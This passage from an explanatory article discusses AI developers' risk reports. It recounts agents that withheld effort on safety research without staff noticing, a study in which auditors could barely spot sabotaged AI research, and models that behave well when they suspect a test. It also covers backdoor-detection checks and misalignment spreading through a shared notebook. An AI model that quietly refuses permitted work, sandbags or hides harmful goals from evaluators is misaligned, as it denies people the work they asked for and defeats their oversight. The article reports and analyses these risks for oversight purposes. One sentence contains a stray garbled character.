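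This case shows how a score can miss work that an agent chooses not to do. The agents were improving the old methods, so there was still progress to measure. The refusal was recorded in plain text, and someone who read the notebook each day could have found it the day an agent first wrote it down. The work was research rather than product code, and nobody has suggested that the agents planted anything.

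Anthropic found the episode troubling because the agents had held back on safety research without staff noticing. Mowshowitz thinks Claude had some reason to be uneasy, since someone could misuse new ways of making models misaligned. He blames the process, and perhaps a lack of trust, more than the model's values. He argues that Claude should be free to refuse as long as it does so openly. This rule is sensible for coding agents too. A project could ask each agent to list any part of a task that it declined or left unfinished, and compare that list with the work it submitted.

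Reading the records does not always help. In a November 2026 study, auditors with full records did little better than chance at recognising sabotaged AI research. That study also looked at research work rather than product code.

### Can a developer judge its own models?

The best reason to publish these reports is that they break a general assurance into separate claims that outsiders can challenge. METR could point to a particular survey or a missing test, and Anthropic changed its report in response. Regular updates also make it harder for a company to quietly drop an awkward subject. Bowman found that studying real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

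Mowshowitz was sceptical of the reports at first but now welcomes them, partly because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing mistakes that it could have kept to itself, such as the training error, the unmonitored agents and the withheld effort.

The main objection is that Anthropic is assessing its own models and relies partly on their good behaviour in tests. The company has a commercial interest in a low risk rating. A model that was good at hiding harmful goals would also behave well when it suspected a test, so the evidence is weakest in the case that matters most. AISI had the same difficulty interpreting the good behaviour of Anthropic's newer models. Anthropic argues that a model's awareness of being tested only partly undermines the assessments, but Mowshowitz thinks it would undermine them much more if the model were dangerous.

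In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request external reviews of risk reports. Mowshowitz says the trust had not requested one for the August report. METR's later review relied only on the report itself.

The objection weakens the argument about detection less. Anthropic can measure how often its reviewers catch backdoors, without trusting the model, by planting known ones in pull requests. An outside group could choose the backdoors and publish the result, which would be much stronger evidence than the model behaving well in another round of staged tests.

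### Comparable documents

As of early December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published another company-wide risk report. Under its own schedule, the next one is due by mid-February 2027.

Other developers publish some of the same evidence, but they usually make less of an overall argument from it. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares several of these documents. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 contains more relevant evidence than xAI's for Grok 4.1, including evidence about monitoring. Meta's report on Muse Spark is better than either because it combines its evidence into an overall assessment of the risk of losing control of the model.

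Redwood Research's main complaint is that OpenAI, xAI and Meta do not discuss in their documents how harmful behaviour could spread between running copies of a model, as the reluctance did through the shared notebook. Anthropic did discuss this in its April report, but Redwood Research found that it had not properly taken the的risk into account in its overall assessment.

METR has also run a pilot study of the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI use internally, summarized in URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*. Assessing several companies at once makes them easier to compare, and an outsider is in charge, although METR still depends on the companies for access.
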